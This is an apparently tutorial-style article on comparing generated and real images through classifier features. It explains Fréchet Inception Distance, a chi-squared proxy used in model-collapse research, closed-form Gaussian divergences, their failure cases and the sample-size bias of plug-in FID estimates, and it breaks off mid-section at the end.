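# Measuring drift in generative models with classifier features: Fréchet distances and chi-squared proxies

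## Why generated data are compared through a classifier's features

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a single number that summarises how much a collection of computer-generated images differs from a collection of real ones. To compute it, a researcher passes both collections through a neural network already trained to recognise objects, records the network's internal description of each image as a list of numbers, and compares the average and spread of those lists. Researchers have ranked image generators by FID since 2017. Related scores use the same method with a different network or formula. For example, a 2026 study of models trained on their own output used a chi-squared divergence instead of a Fréchet distance. All these scores replace the hard problem of comparing two distributions of images with the easier one of comparing summary statistics, which has drawbacks.

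### Samples without densities

A generative model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over images, sounds or other items. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns a vector of random noise into an image, and it is trained against a discriminator network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps. Drawing a sample from either kind of model is easy, but computing the density, the function that gives the relative probability of every possible image, is usually hard. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, point out that the likelihood of many interesting models is computationally intractable. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real photographs either, so an evaluator has samples from both distributions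 but neither density. Some measures treat the generator as a black box and need only its images, as the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes.

Drift is a change in the distribution of a model's outputs relative to a reference distribution, usually real data. A developer who releases a new version of an image model wants to know whether its images have moved closer to the real ones or further away. Changing a sampler setting, such as the number of denoising steps in a diffusion model, can shift the outputs even though the network's weights stay the same. Drift can also build up when each new model trains partly on the output of the last. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies this last case, in which a model can move further from the real data with each training round, a failure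 known as model collapse.

Even if a model's likelihood could be computed, it would be a poor measure of sample quality. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that draws from an excellent density model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. The mixture's log-likelihood on any image is lower than the excellent model's by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm). The log-likelihoods of competing models on small colour photographs can differ by thousands of nats, so this penalty is comparatively small, even though almost all of the mixture's samples are noise. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing samples but has a terrible likelihood on new images.

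### Why pixels serve badly

The obvious way to compare two sets of images is pixel by pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An image from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, has 28 × 28 pixels with one value each, or 784 numbers.

Distances between images' pixel values are a poor measure of how different the images look. If a pattern of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves one pixel to the right, every pixel flips between black and white. This is the largest change the format allows, but the pattern looks the same to a person. The effect is smaller in natural images but still present. Theis and colleagues cropped the top-left 28 × 28 pixels from each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then slid the cropping window diagonally, one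 pixel at a time. For each shifted crop, they found the closest original crop by Euclidean distance. In the examples they show, the closest crop came from a different image after a shift of only two pixels.

The mean and covariance of raw pixels have little to do with whether images contain recognisable objects. The mean of many thousand photographs is a blur, and the covariance measures which pixels tend to be bright together.

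Estimating the densities directly does not work well either. The traditional method, the Parzen window, places a small Gaussian bump on every generated sample and treats the sum of the bumps as the model's density. Theis and colleagues tested it on patches of only 6 × 6 pixels, using a Gaussian whose true likelihood they knew, and the estimate was far from the true value even with a very large number of samples. On handwritten digits, the method ranked a simple k-means model (313 nats) above samples from the true distribution (243 nats), which makes it unsuitable for evaluating models.

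Another approach estimates the ratio of the two densities without estimating either one, since a chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence requires only the ratio. The usual technique trains a new classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart and computes the ratio from its output. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, showed that when two distributions lie far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while its estimate of the ratio is still poor, so the training loss gives little guidance about how large the ratio should be. They call this the density-chasm problem and observed it whenever the KL divergence exceeded roughly 20 nats. They note that the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats in high dimensions.

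Their toy case uses one-dimensional data, two Gaussians with standard deviations of one millionth and one, and a model of the correct form with a single free parameter, so neither high dimensionality nor a misspecified model can explain the error. With 10,000 samples from each Gaussian, the estimate was still far from the right answer. Over the range they tested, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

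*Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) stresses that distance and dimension are separate obstacles, since a method that can handle distributions that are far apart may still fail with thousands of coordinates. Drifting image models can present both obstacles at once. Many researchers also suppose that real images occupy only a thin surface within pixel space. If so, another problem arises, because two thin surfaces may barely intersect, and the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite for distributions that do not overlap at all, however alike the images look.

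Ratio estimation can still work when two distributions are far apart. Rhodes and colleagues insert a chain of intermediate distributions between them, estimate the ratio across each short gap and multiply the results. They recovered mutual information (itself a KL divergence) of more than 30 nats this way. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) learns the path between the distributions and reports reliable estimates on high-dimensional problems built to have a wide gap between them. Success on such test problems doesn't show that a method can measure the drift of an image generator. *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (2026) still warns of severe statistical error in moderate to high dimensions when an estimator first fits the densities or their ratio. Khelifa and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the chi-squared divergence for a ten-dimensional synthetic problem,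 but they judged such estimates too variable to trust for images, so there they measured drift in the features of a fixed network.

### What a feature extractor records

An image classifier is a network that takes in pixels and outputs one score for each class, such as "dog" or "truck". Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before it. The final layer usually computes each class score as a weighted sum of its inputs, with different weights for each class. The vector of these inputs is called the penultimate-layer features.

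Because the last step is so simple, training favours features that already place images of different classes in different regions. A small shift rarely changes an image's class, so training also favours features that change little under such shifts. These features aren't guaranteed to agree with human perception, but there is decent evidence that they do so better than the older alternatives. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared network features with classic image-similarity measures on a large set of human similarity judgements. The features agreed with the judgements better by large margins across several architectures, including networks trained without labels. The judgements concerned individual images, so they support the use of these features more than any particular way of summarising the features of a whole set of images.

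A network used in this way is called a feature extractor. FID uses Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photos from 1,000 object classes, and takes 2,048 numbers per image from its last pooling layer. Khelifa and colleagues instead trained a small auxiliary classifier once on each dataset they studied.

The extractor must stay fixed across all the measurements a researcher wants to compare. Suppose someone doubles every penultimate feature of a classifier and halves the weights of its final layer. The class scores stay the same, but every squared distance between feature vectors becomes four times as large. A chi-squared divergence would not change in this case, because it is invariant under invertible maps, but it would change if the extractor were replaced with a separately trained network, which discards different information. If the extractor changes between training rounds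 three and four, a jump in the score could come from the generator or from the new extractor.

With the features in hand, FID and the chi-squared proxy both reduce each set of images to a mean vector and a covariance matrix. The mean vector holds the average of each feature. The covariance matrix holds each feature's variance on its diagonal and, everywhere else, the covariance of a pair of features, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Imagine an extractor with only two features, one high for images with wheels and the other high for images with blue sky, and sets of four images each:

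| Set | Features (wheels, sky) | Mean | Variances | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | (0,0), (0,2), (2,0), (2,2) | (1,1) | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Generator with too many wheels | (1,0), (1,2), (3,0), (3,2) | (2,1) | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Generator stuck on one image | (1,1) four times | (1,1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Generator that ties wheels to sky | (0,0), (0,0), (2,2), (2,2) | (1,1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

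The mean alone shows only the surplus of wheels, and the variances are needed to detect the stuck generator. The last generator produces the right amounts of wheels and sky, with the right spread in each, but it never produces one without the other, which only the covariance shows. With 2,048 features, the mean has 2,048 entries and the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct ones, all of which the researcher must estimate from the available images.

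### What the extractor cannot reveal

A feature extractor throws information away, and a theorem fixes the direction of the loss. Write P for the distribution of generated images and Q for the distribution of real ones, with densities p and q. The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the reference, of the squared difference between the density ratio and one:

χ²(P‖Q) = E_Q[(p/q − 1)²].

It belongs to the family of f-divergences, which have the form D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(p/q)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = (u − 1)² gives chi-squared, and f(u) = u log u gives KL. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove the data-processing inequality for the whole family: passing data from both distributions through the same fixed map cannot increase the divergence between them. In symbols, if φ is the extractor and φ(P) is the distribution of features when the images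 come from P, then

D_f(φ(P)‖φ(Q)) ≤ D_f(P‖Q).

At any feature vector, the ratio of the two feature densities equals the average of p/q over the real images that share that vector. A convex function of an average never exceeds the average of the function, so merging images that share a feature vector cannot increase a divergence that averages a convex function of p/q over real images.

The divergence can shrink to zero. Suppose the real data contain left-facing cats, right-facing cats, left-facing dogs and right-facing dogs in equal parts, and a generator gets the dogs right but draws every cat facing left. The density ratios of generated to real data are 2, 0, 1 and 1, so the chi-squared divergence is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. An extractor that separates cats from dogs but ignores direction turns both distributions into half cats and half dogs, so the divergence between the extracted features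 is zero.

A real difference between two feature distributions means that the image distributions also differ, but different image distributions can produce the same feature distribution. This matters in practice because classifier training favors features that leave out information that does not help predict the labels.

The guarantee applies to the true distributions of the features, so Gaussians fitted to a finite sample can give a chi-squared value above the true divergence between the image distributions. The Fréchet distance is outside the family, and a fixed map can increase it. For example, doubling every feature quadruples FID, which is by convention the squared distance between the two Gaussians.

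### From the Inception Score to FID

Human raters were an early standard for image quality. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) hired online annotators to tell generated images from real ones, but the results depended on the task's setup and the annotators' motivation. When annotators received feedback on their mistakes, they became better at spotting flaws, and their verdicts changed drastically.

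As an automatic substitute the same paper proposed the Inception Score. It runs each generated image x through an Inception classifier to obtain the predicted label probabilities p(y|x), averages these over all images to obtain p(y), and computes

exp(E_x[KL(p(y|x)‖p(y))]).

The score is high when the classifier assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images are spread over many classes. Salimans and colleagues found that it correlated well with human judgement, and they recommended computing it on about 50,000 images because it partly measures diversity.

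The Inception Score is unsuitable for measuring drift because its formula does not use real images. A generator that could produce only one flawless picture of each ImageNet class would earn the maximum score. The 2016 paper did compare generated data with real data in its "feature matching" method, which trained the generator to reproduce the mean of the real images' features at an intermediate layer of the discriminator. However, this method compares only the means, and its feature extractor keeps changing during training.

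Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) combined these ideas in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mainly about learning rates for GANs. They started from the fact that two distributions are equal exactly when they give the same average to every function in a sufficiently rich set. For these functions they used polynomials of the Inception features, stopping at degree two "for practical reasons", which leaves the mean and the covariance. They treated the features as Gaussian because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so adds the least further structure. They then compared the two Gaussians using the Fréchet distance, with every training image on the real side and 50,000 images on the generated side. The distance is named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who studied a distance between probability laws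 in 1957. According to Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, Fréchet's friend Paul Lévy had proposed it.

Heusel and colleagues argued that FID was better than the Inception Score by testing both on photographs of celebrity faces damaged in six ways, including blur, noise and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage, whereas the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even improved. The comparison somewhat favored FID, because the Inception Score relies on ImageNet's classes, which are mostly objects and animals.

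FID was still adopted quickly. It needs only unlabelled samples, gives a single number, and uses a network that GAN researchers already used for the Inception Score. Most importantly, it compares the generated samples with a reference set. *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the Inception Score as the most popular metric of the previous two years and FID as far better, but gives counterexamples in which FID disagrees with human judgement. By the time of the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), the two scores were the most widely used measures in the field. The survey also reports a small test with twelve participants and three GANs trained on faces, in which neither score was consistent with the human judgements.

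## What two Gaussian fits can and cannot say: the mathematics

FID compares two sets of features using only their means and covariances. The chi-squared proxy also uses the individual real feature vectors, as the points where it compares the two fitted Gaussians. Fitting Gaussians turns a very hard estimation problem into one with an exact formula. In general, unless the densities are sufficiently smooth, the error of an estimate shrinks only like N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions, as Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues (2019) explain in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences*. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many samples, and classifier features often have hundreds of dimensions.

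The formulas are exact for Gaussians, but Wu notes recent work arguing that Inception features often are not Gaussian. For non-Gaussian features, a Fréchet distance computed from the true means and covariances can understate the distance between the feature distributions but never overstate it. A chi-squared divergence computed from the same means and covariances can be much too low, or infinite even when the true divergence is small.

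The generated images' features have distribution P, with mean m_P and covariance Σ_P, and the real images' features have distribution Q, with mean m_Q and covariance Σ_Q.

### The Fréchet distance, term by term

The Fréchet distance (FD) between the two Gaussian fits is

FD = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the means. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr Σ_P is the total variance of the generated features. The exponent ½ denotes the matrix square root, which multiplied by itself gives the original matrix.

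This formula is the solution to a transport problem. Suppose we pair feature vectors drawn from one Gaussian with feature vectors drawn from the other, which mathematicians call a coupling. FD is the smallest average squared distance between paired vectors over all possible couplings, and its square root is the 2-Wasserstein distance.

The one-dimensional case shows where the terms come from. Wu traces it to Fréchet's 1957 paper. Let X and Y have means a and b and standard deviations s and t, and let ρ be the correlation that a coupling creates between them. Then

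average of (X − Y)² = (a − b)² + s² + t² − 2ρst.

The coupling affects only ρ, so the coupling with the highest correlation gives the minimum. Any one-dimensional Gaussian is a shifted and stretched copy of any other, so a correlation of 1 is possible, and the minimum is (a − b)² + (s − t)². Dowson and Landau later extended the result to many dimensions, where the last term of the general formula corresponds to 2ρst.

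The general formula also becomes simple when the two covariance matrices share their axes, which means that a single set of perpendicular directions leaves both sets of features uncorrelated. The problem then splits into separate one-dimensional problems. If s_i and t_i are the standard deviations of the generated and real features along direction i, then

FD = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + Σ_i (s_i − t_i)².

The earlier example with two features, wheels and sky, fits this form. The generator with too many wheels has an FD of 1, all from the difference in means. The generator stuck on one image has an FD of 2, because it loses a standard deviation of 1 in each of two directions. The generator that ties wheels to sky has a variance of 2 along the direction in which both features rise, and a variance of 0 along the one in which one rises as the other falls. The real images have a variance of 1 in both directions,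 so the FD is (√2 − 1)² + (0 − 1)², or about 1.17.

FD depends on the scale of the features, so directions in which they vary a lot tend to dominate the score. If the real features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, a generator that loses all variation there adds only 0.01 to the score. If the standard deviation is 10 in another direction, a generator with a standard deviation of 11 adds 1.

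The square root of FD is a true distance between Gaussians, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. This is convenient for measuring drift over several training rounds, because the root of the FD between the real data and round ten can't exceed the sum of the roots for the ten individual steps. The chi-squared and KL divergences don't satisfy such a bound in general, and both can change when P and Q are swapped.

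### A lower bound on the true distance

The actual feature distributions, which need not be Gaussian, also have a 2-Wasserstein distance between them. Gelbrich proved in 1990 that its square is never smaller than the value of the Gaussian formula:

FD ≤ W₂²(P, Q).

For any coupling, the average squared distance equals the squared gap between the means, plus the total variance of both distributions, minus twice the sum of the covariances between matched features. The coupling affects this average only through the covariances between the two sets of features. For every coupling of the true distributions, some coupling of the two Gaussians has the same covariances, because there is a joint Gaussian for every valid covariance matrix. The lowest average squared distance between the Gaussians therefore can't be higher than the lowest between the true distributions.

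*Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) uses this bound to show that replacing each class of a labelled dataset with a Gaussian never increases a transport distance between datasets. The result does not extend to every kind of transport. *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives a counterexample for adapted transport, a variant for processes that unfold in time, in which a coupling may not use future information.

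A large FD is therefore stronger evidence that two feature distributions differ than a small FD is that they match. If the means and covariances were known exactly, an FD of 5 would prove that the squared distance between the distributions is at least 5, whatever their shapes, while an FD of 0 would prove only that their means and covariances match. In practice, sampling error in the means and covariances can push the score above the true distance.

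Suppose a real feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, while the generated feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both have the same mean and variance, so FD is 0, although a histogram would show the difference. The optimal coupling of the two distributions sends every negative value to −1 and every positive value to +1, with a mean squared distance of 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40. The chi-squared divergence between the Gaussian fits is also 0, even though the true chi-squared divergence is infinite.

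The bound is an equality for a wider class of distributions than Gaussians. Wu explains that equality holds whenever both distributions have ellipsoidal contours and the same radial profile, the function that determines how density changes from the centre outwards. For example, two uniform distributions on solid ellipsoids qualify, even though they have no tails. When the profiles differ, the formula in general gives only a lower bound.

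### The recipe for the chi-squared proxy

Khelifa and colleagues wanted the chi-squared divergence χ²(P‖Q) rather than a transport distance, because their theory of recursive training is about this divergence. One attraction was that it responds very simply to fresh data. If a fraction α of a training set is real and the rest comes from the current model, the divergence of the mixture from the real data is exactly (1 − α)² times the model's own divergence. For images, they estimated the divergence after each training round as follows:

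1. Draw 1,000 images from the current generator and 1,000 from the real training set, which is CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST.
2. Pass all of them through a classifier trained once on that dataset, and record the penultimate-layer features.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of each set of features. Add a small constant ε to the diagonal of both covariance matrices so that the computer can invert them reliably.
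4. At the feature vector x of each real image, compute the density of the generated images' Gaussian, p_f(x), and the density of the real images' Gaussian, q_f(x). Then take the ratio of the two.
5. Subtract one from each ratio, square the result, and average over the 1,000 real images.

As a formula, with x_1 to x_M the real feature vectors and M = 1,000, the proxy is

χ²_feat = (1/M) Σ_m (p_f(x_m)/q_f(x_m) − 1)².

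The code computes the logarithms of the densities because densities in many dimensions can be extremely large or small. It uses a Cholesky factorisation, which writes each covariance matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose, to avoid inverting the matrix directly.

The paper presents this average as a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate from random draws) of the divergence between the two Gaussians. It writes the real features as draws from q_f, but they come from the real feature distribution, and q_f is only a Gaussian with the same mean and (apart from ε) the same covariance. The proxy can therefore differ from both the divergence between the Gaussian fits and the divergence between the true feature distributions.

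The gap can be large even in one dimension. Suppose the real feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the generated feature has mean 0 and variance 2. Without ε, the Gaussian fits have variances 1 and 2, and the chi-squared divergence between them is infinite, for reasons explained below. But the recipe only evaluates the density ratio at −1 and +1, where it is about 0.91. The proxy is therefore about (0.91 − 1)², or 0.008, and a larger sample would not change this.

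An average over finitely many images is also always finite, so even when the true divergence is infinite, the estimate is an ordinary-looking number that may depend mostly on a few extreme real images. The small sample and the choice of ε add further errors.

### The chi-squared divergence between two Gaussians

The divergence between the Gaussian fits themselves has a closed form, which Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, prove in an appendix to a paper about measuring the importance of variables. Writing δ for m_P − m_Q and |Σ| for the determinant of Σ,

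1 + χ² = |Σ_Q| / (|Σ_P|^½ |2Σ_Q − Σ_P|^½) × exp(δᵀ(2Σ_Q − Σ_P)⁻¹δ).

This holds when 2Σ_Q − Σ_P is positive definite, which means the generated features have less than twice the variance of the real features in every direction, including those that combine many features. Otherwise the divergence is infinite.

The condition comes from the tails. Expanding the square in the definition of the divergence gives 1 + χ² = ∫ p²/q. In one dimension with both means at zero, p² falls like exp(−x²/σ_P²), where σ_P² is the generated variance, while 1/q grows like exp(x²/(2σ_Q²)), where σ_Q² is the real variance. If σ_P² is less than 2σ_Q², p² falls faster than 1/q grows, and the integral is finite. If σ_P² equals 2σ_Q², the integrand is constant, and if σ_P² is larger, the integrand grows, so the integral is infinite in both cases. The infinite value comes entirely from regions where both Gaussians have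 almost no probability and there may be no images.

With equal means, only the variance ratio r = σ_P²/σ_Q² matters in one dimension:

1 + χ² = 1/√(r(2 − r)).

The divergence is 0 at r = 1 and has the same value at r as at 2 − r. It is about 0.155 when the generated variance is either half or one and a half times the real variance, and about 6.1 when the generated variance is either 1% or 199% of the real variance. Halving the variance in one direction raises the divergence only slightly, whereas doubling it makes the divergence infinite. This asymmetry matters because recursive training can either shrink or increase the variance. Khelifa and colleagues mention loss of diversity as a typical sign of collapse, but in their ten-dimensional example with 10% fresh data, the samples spread out.

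Excess variance also magnifies the effect of a shift in the mean. If the real and generated variances are both 1 and the mean shifts by half a standard deviation, the exponential factor is exp(0.25), or about 1.28. The same shift gives a factor of exp(0.25/0.1), or about 12.2, if the generated variance is 1.9.

Unlike FD, the formula measures every shift relative to the variances in the same direction. Suppose both variances are 0.01 in some direction and the means differ by 0.1, which is one standard deviation. FD rises by only 0.01. If nothing else differs, the chi-squared divergence is e − 1 (about 1.72), the same as for a one-standard-deviation shift in a direction with a variance of 100. A direction in which the features barely vary can therefore affect the proxy as much as any other, unless ε is much larger than the variance in that direction.

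### The same drift under different formulas

KL divergence is a useful third measure, because it depends on the density ratio, as chi-squared does, but is less sensitive to the tails. For one-dimensional Gaussians it is

KL(P‖Q) = ½(δ²/σ_Q² + r − 1 − ln r),

as van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, record. It is finite for every positive r. The table compares the measures for several kinds of drift, starting from real features with a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Whatever the table does not list stays unchanged.

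| Change in the generated features | FD | KL | ln(1 + χ²) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 1 in one direction | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Variance halves in one direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.155 |
| Variance doubles in one direction | 0.17 | 0.15 | infinite | infinite |
| Variance rises by 10% in 512 directions | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Variance rises by 10% in 2,048 directions | 4.9 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 29,500 |

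The last two rows apply the same small change, r = 1.1, in every direction. FD and KL add up over directions, so four times as many directions give four times the score. For chi-squared, 1 + χ² multiplies across directions. Each direction contributes a factor of about 1.005, so 1 + χ² is about 13.1 over 512 directions and the fourth power of that over 2,048.

Small changes in the drift have similarly large effects on χ². If the variance rises by 11% instead of 10% in all 2,048 directions, FD increases from 4.9 to 5.9, while χ² increases from about 29,500 to about 260,000. A raw chi-squared value therefore means little without the number of features, and a ninefold increase between two training rounds may reflect a tiny change in each feature.

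Doubling the variance in a single direction out of thousands makes the chi-squared divergence infinite, although FD and KL increase by less than they would if one feature's mean shifted by one standard deviation. The threshold is at r = 2 because the divergence squares the density ratio, not because the distribution changes abruptly there.

### Taking the logarithm

The table includes ln(1 + χ²) because it is often a better scale. Van Erven and Harremoës identify it as the Rényi divergence of order 2. Rényi divergences form a family in which a parameter, the order, controls how much weight large density ratios receive, and KL is the member of order 1. The divergences never decrease as the order rises, which gives

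KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ².

Rényi divergences add over independent components. The order-2 divergence is log(1 + χ²), where 1 + χ² is the average under Q of the squared density ratio. When the features are independent, the density ratio is a product with one factor per feature, so the average of its square is the product of the per-feature averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The 10% increase in variance scores 2.6 in 512 directions and 10.3 in 2,048, which is about 0.005 per direction in both cases. Dividing by the number of directions relies on the directions being independent under both Gaussians, which is possible when the covariance matrices share their axes.

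For a pure shift in the mean with unit variances, ln(1 + χ²) equals FD. For small changes in variance, ln(1 + χ²) is roughly twice the KL divergence, which fits the remark by Khelifa and colleagues that chi-squared and KL agree up to constant factors when errors are small. No such constant exists when the drift is large.

The logarithm makes large values readable, but infinite values remain infinite. Lowering the order raises the variance ratio r at which this happens. In van Erven and Harremoës's formula for Gaussians, the divergence of order α > 1 is finite only if r < α/(α − 1), so the generated variance must be less than 2 times the real variance at order 2, 3 times at order 1.5 and 11 times at order 1.1. At order 1, where the divergence is KL, the ratio has no upper limit.

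### How the Gaussian fit breaks the data-processing guarantee

A fixed feature extractor cannot increase a chi-squared divergence, by the data-processing inequality. Fitting Gaussians to the features can increase it, even with unlimited data, so a large value from the fits does not prove that the divergence between the image distributions is at least that large.

The inequality covers any procedure that processes each item separately, using the same rule for both distributions. The rule can be random, as van Erven and Harremoës point out. Fitting a Gaussian is not such a procedure, because it replaces the whole distribution with one that depends on the original's mean and covariance. For example, if two datasets are mixed half and half, item-by-item processing produces a half-and-half mixture of the two processed datasets, but a Gaussian fitted to the mixture is usually not a mixture of the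 two separate Gaussian fits.

A counterexample needs only one feature. Suppose that most images have feature values from a narrow Gaussian, N(0, 1), and a minority have values from a broad one, N(0, 100), where the second number is the variance. The minority makes up 10% of the real images and 30% of the generated ones:

P = 0.7 N(0, 1) + 0.3 N(0, 100)

Q = 0.9 N(0, 1) + 0.1 N(0, 100).

The true chi-squared divergence is modest, and the data-processing inequality itself proves it. Imagine that each image first receives a label, "narrow" or "broad", and that its feature value is then drawn from the corresponding Gaussian. The second step is the same random rule for both distributions, so it cannot increase the divergence between the labels. That divergence is

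(0.7 − 0.9)²/0.9 + (0.3 − 0.1)²/0.1 ≈ 0.044 + 0.4 ≈ 0.44.

The true χ² between P and Q is therefore at most about 0.44.

The Gaussians fitted to P and Q both have mean 0. The variance of P is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7, and the variance of Q is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The ratio is about 2.8, which is above 2, so the chi-squared divergence between the fits is infinite. The density ratio of the original mixtures never exceeds 3 because they have the same broad component in their tails, but the fitted Gaussians have different tails, so their density ratio grows without limit.

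KL also loses its guarantee here, but the error is limited. The Gaussian fits give a KL divergence of about 0.39, while the true value is at most about 0.15, the KL divergence between the labels. FD is (√30.7 − √10.9)², or about 5.0. Gelbrich's bound still holds, so the true squared distance is at least 5.0. It is at most 16.2, the mean squared displacement from leaving the shared parts of the two mixtures in place and shrinking the generator's surplus of broad values to one tenth of their size.

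The Gaussian fit can also err in the opposite direction. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example in which P has the density e^(−2|x|), with a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and Q is the standard Gaussian. The KL divergence is about 0.17, but every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is infinite, and so is χ². The variance of P is 0.5, so the Gaussian fits give a χ² of only about 0.155. Someone who saw only the fits would conclude that the generated feature had slightly too little spread.

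The rule for fresh data, one of the reasons for choosing chi-squared, fails in the same way. Suppose the real and generated features are both Gaussian with mean 0, with variances 1 and 1.9. The divergence is about 1.29. If a training set is half real and half generated, its true divergence from the real data is a quarter of that, or about 0.32. A Gaussian fitted to this training set has variance 1.45, and its divergence is only about 0.12. The divergence computed from the fits therefore falls by a factor of about 11, when the true divergence falls by a factor of 4. For small drifts the discrepancy nearly disappears, because the Gaussian value is then roughly proportional to (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of the variances, and mixing in half real data halves r − 1.

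None of this means that means and second moments are useless for bounding a divergence. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) constructs a quantity from the means and second moments of chosen features that, by construction, never exceeds the true divergence. The basic idea is easy to show for χ² and a single statistic g, which can be any function of the features. The difference between the averages of g under P and under Q equals the average, under Q, of (p/q − 1) times the deviation of g from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of χ² times the standard deviation of g under Q. Hence

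χ²(P‖Q) ≥ (E_P[g] − E_Q[g])² / Var_Q(g).

In the mixture example, let g be the square of the feature. Its averages under the two distributions are 30.7 and 10.9, and its variance under Q is about 2,884, so the true χ² is at least 0.14. The labels give an upper limit of 0.44, whereas the Gaussian fits gave infinity. The lower bound requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it depends on the choice of g and is zero whenever the real and generated averages of g agree.

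## Sample size and the Fréchet distance: theory and simulation

The formula for FD requires the true means and covariances, but a researcher with n generated images can only estimate them. The plug-in estimator, which is the usual choice, puts these estimates into the formula as if they were exact. It overstates FD on average, and for a good image generator the error can exceed the true FD.

### Why a perfect generator scores above zero

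Suppose a generator is perfect, so its features have the same distribution as the real ones and the true FD is 0. The measured mean and covariance will still differ slightly from the true values. Since FD cannot be negative, an error in any direction raises the score, and averaging the score over repeated samples does not remove this increase. The null value, the average score for two identical distributions, is therefore above zero for any finite n.

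For Gaussian features, simple arithmetic gives a good approximation. Let the real features follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions whose mean and covariance the researcher knows exactly, and let the generator match it. The n generated images then produce these errors:

- **Means.** The measured mean of each feature has a variance of 1/n, so the d features together add d/n to the score.
- **Variances.** If the measured variance of a feature is 1 + h, its standard deviation is about 1 + h/2, which adds h²/4. The average of h² is 2/n, so each variance adds 1/(2n).
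- **Covariances.** If two independent features have a measured covariance of h, the variance is 1 + h along one diagonal and 1 − h along the other. Both standard deviations are off by about h/2, which adds h²/2. The average of h² is 1/n here, so each covariance also adds 1/(2n).

A covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, so the total is

null value ≈ d/n + d(d + 1)/(4n).

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the full expansion, of which these are the leading terms. With the 2,048 features of Inception-v3 and 50,000 generated images, the means add 0.04 and the 2.1 million covariance entries add 20.98, so a perfect generator scores about 21. With 10,000 images it scores about 105. If the generated and reference sets are both samples of 50,000 images, a perfect generator's score roughly doubles, from 21 to 42.

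Good generators have FIDs of around 2, so Inception features do not behave like 2,048 independent features of variance 1. Their variance is probably smaller and concentrated in fewer directions. In the expansion, when both distributions have the same covariance, two directions with variances v and w together add vw/((v + w)n). This is 1/(2n) if both variances are 1, but only about 0.01/n if one of them is 0.01, so directions in which the features barely vary add almost nothing. If the same total variance of 2,048 were spread evenly over just 100 directions, the null value at 50,000 images would fall from 21 to about 1.1.

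Chen and colleagues found an average plug-in error of about 0.63 for Inception features of seven ImageNet generators at that sample size. They did not measure how the variance was distributed, so their experiment does not test this explanation directly.

### A wrong ranking at 50,000 samples

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues showed the bias on real photographs in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) by computing FID between the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, which come from the same collection and should have a true distance near 0. With 10,000 images, the size of the whole test set, FID was still about 8.1 and falling as the sample grew. Repeated estimates at any one sample size had a standard deviation below 0.5, so an error bar based on repeated sampling would not have revealed the bias.

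Bińkowski and colleagues proved that comparing generators at the same sample size can still rank them in the wrong order, even for one-dimensional Gaussians. Suppose the real feature has a standard deviation of 1, one generator matches it exactly, and another differs only in having a standard deviation of 0.9. The true FDs are 0 and 0.01. With ten samples from each generator, the expected plug-in scores are about 0.155 for the perfect generator and 0.140 for the other. The second generator scores better because its narrower distribution lowers the sampling error by more than the 0.01 difference in true FD.

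They also built an example with 2,048 dimensions. Inception features are never negative, so they drew vectors from Gaussians and replaced every negative entry with zero. They could calculate the true FDs of two such distributions from a third, which served as the reference:

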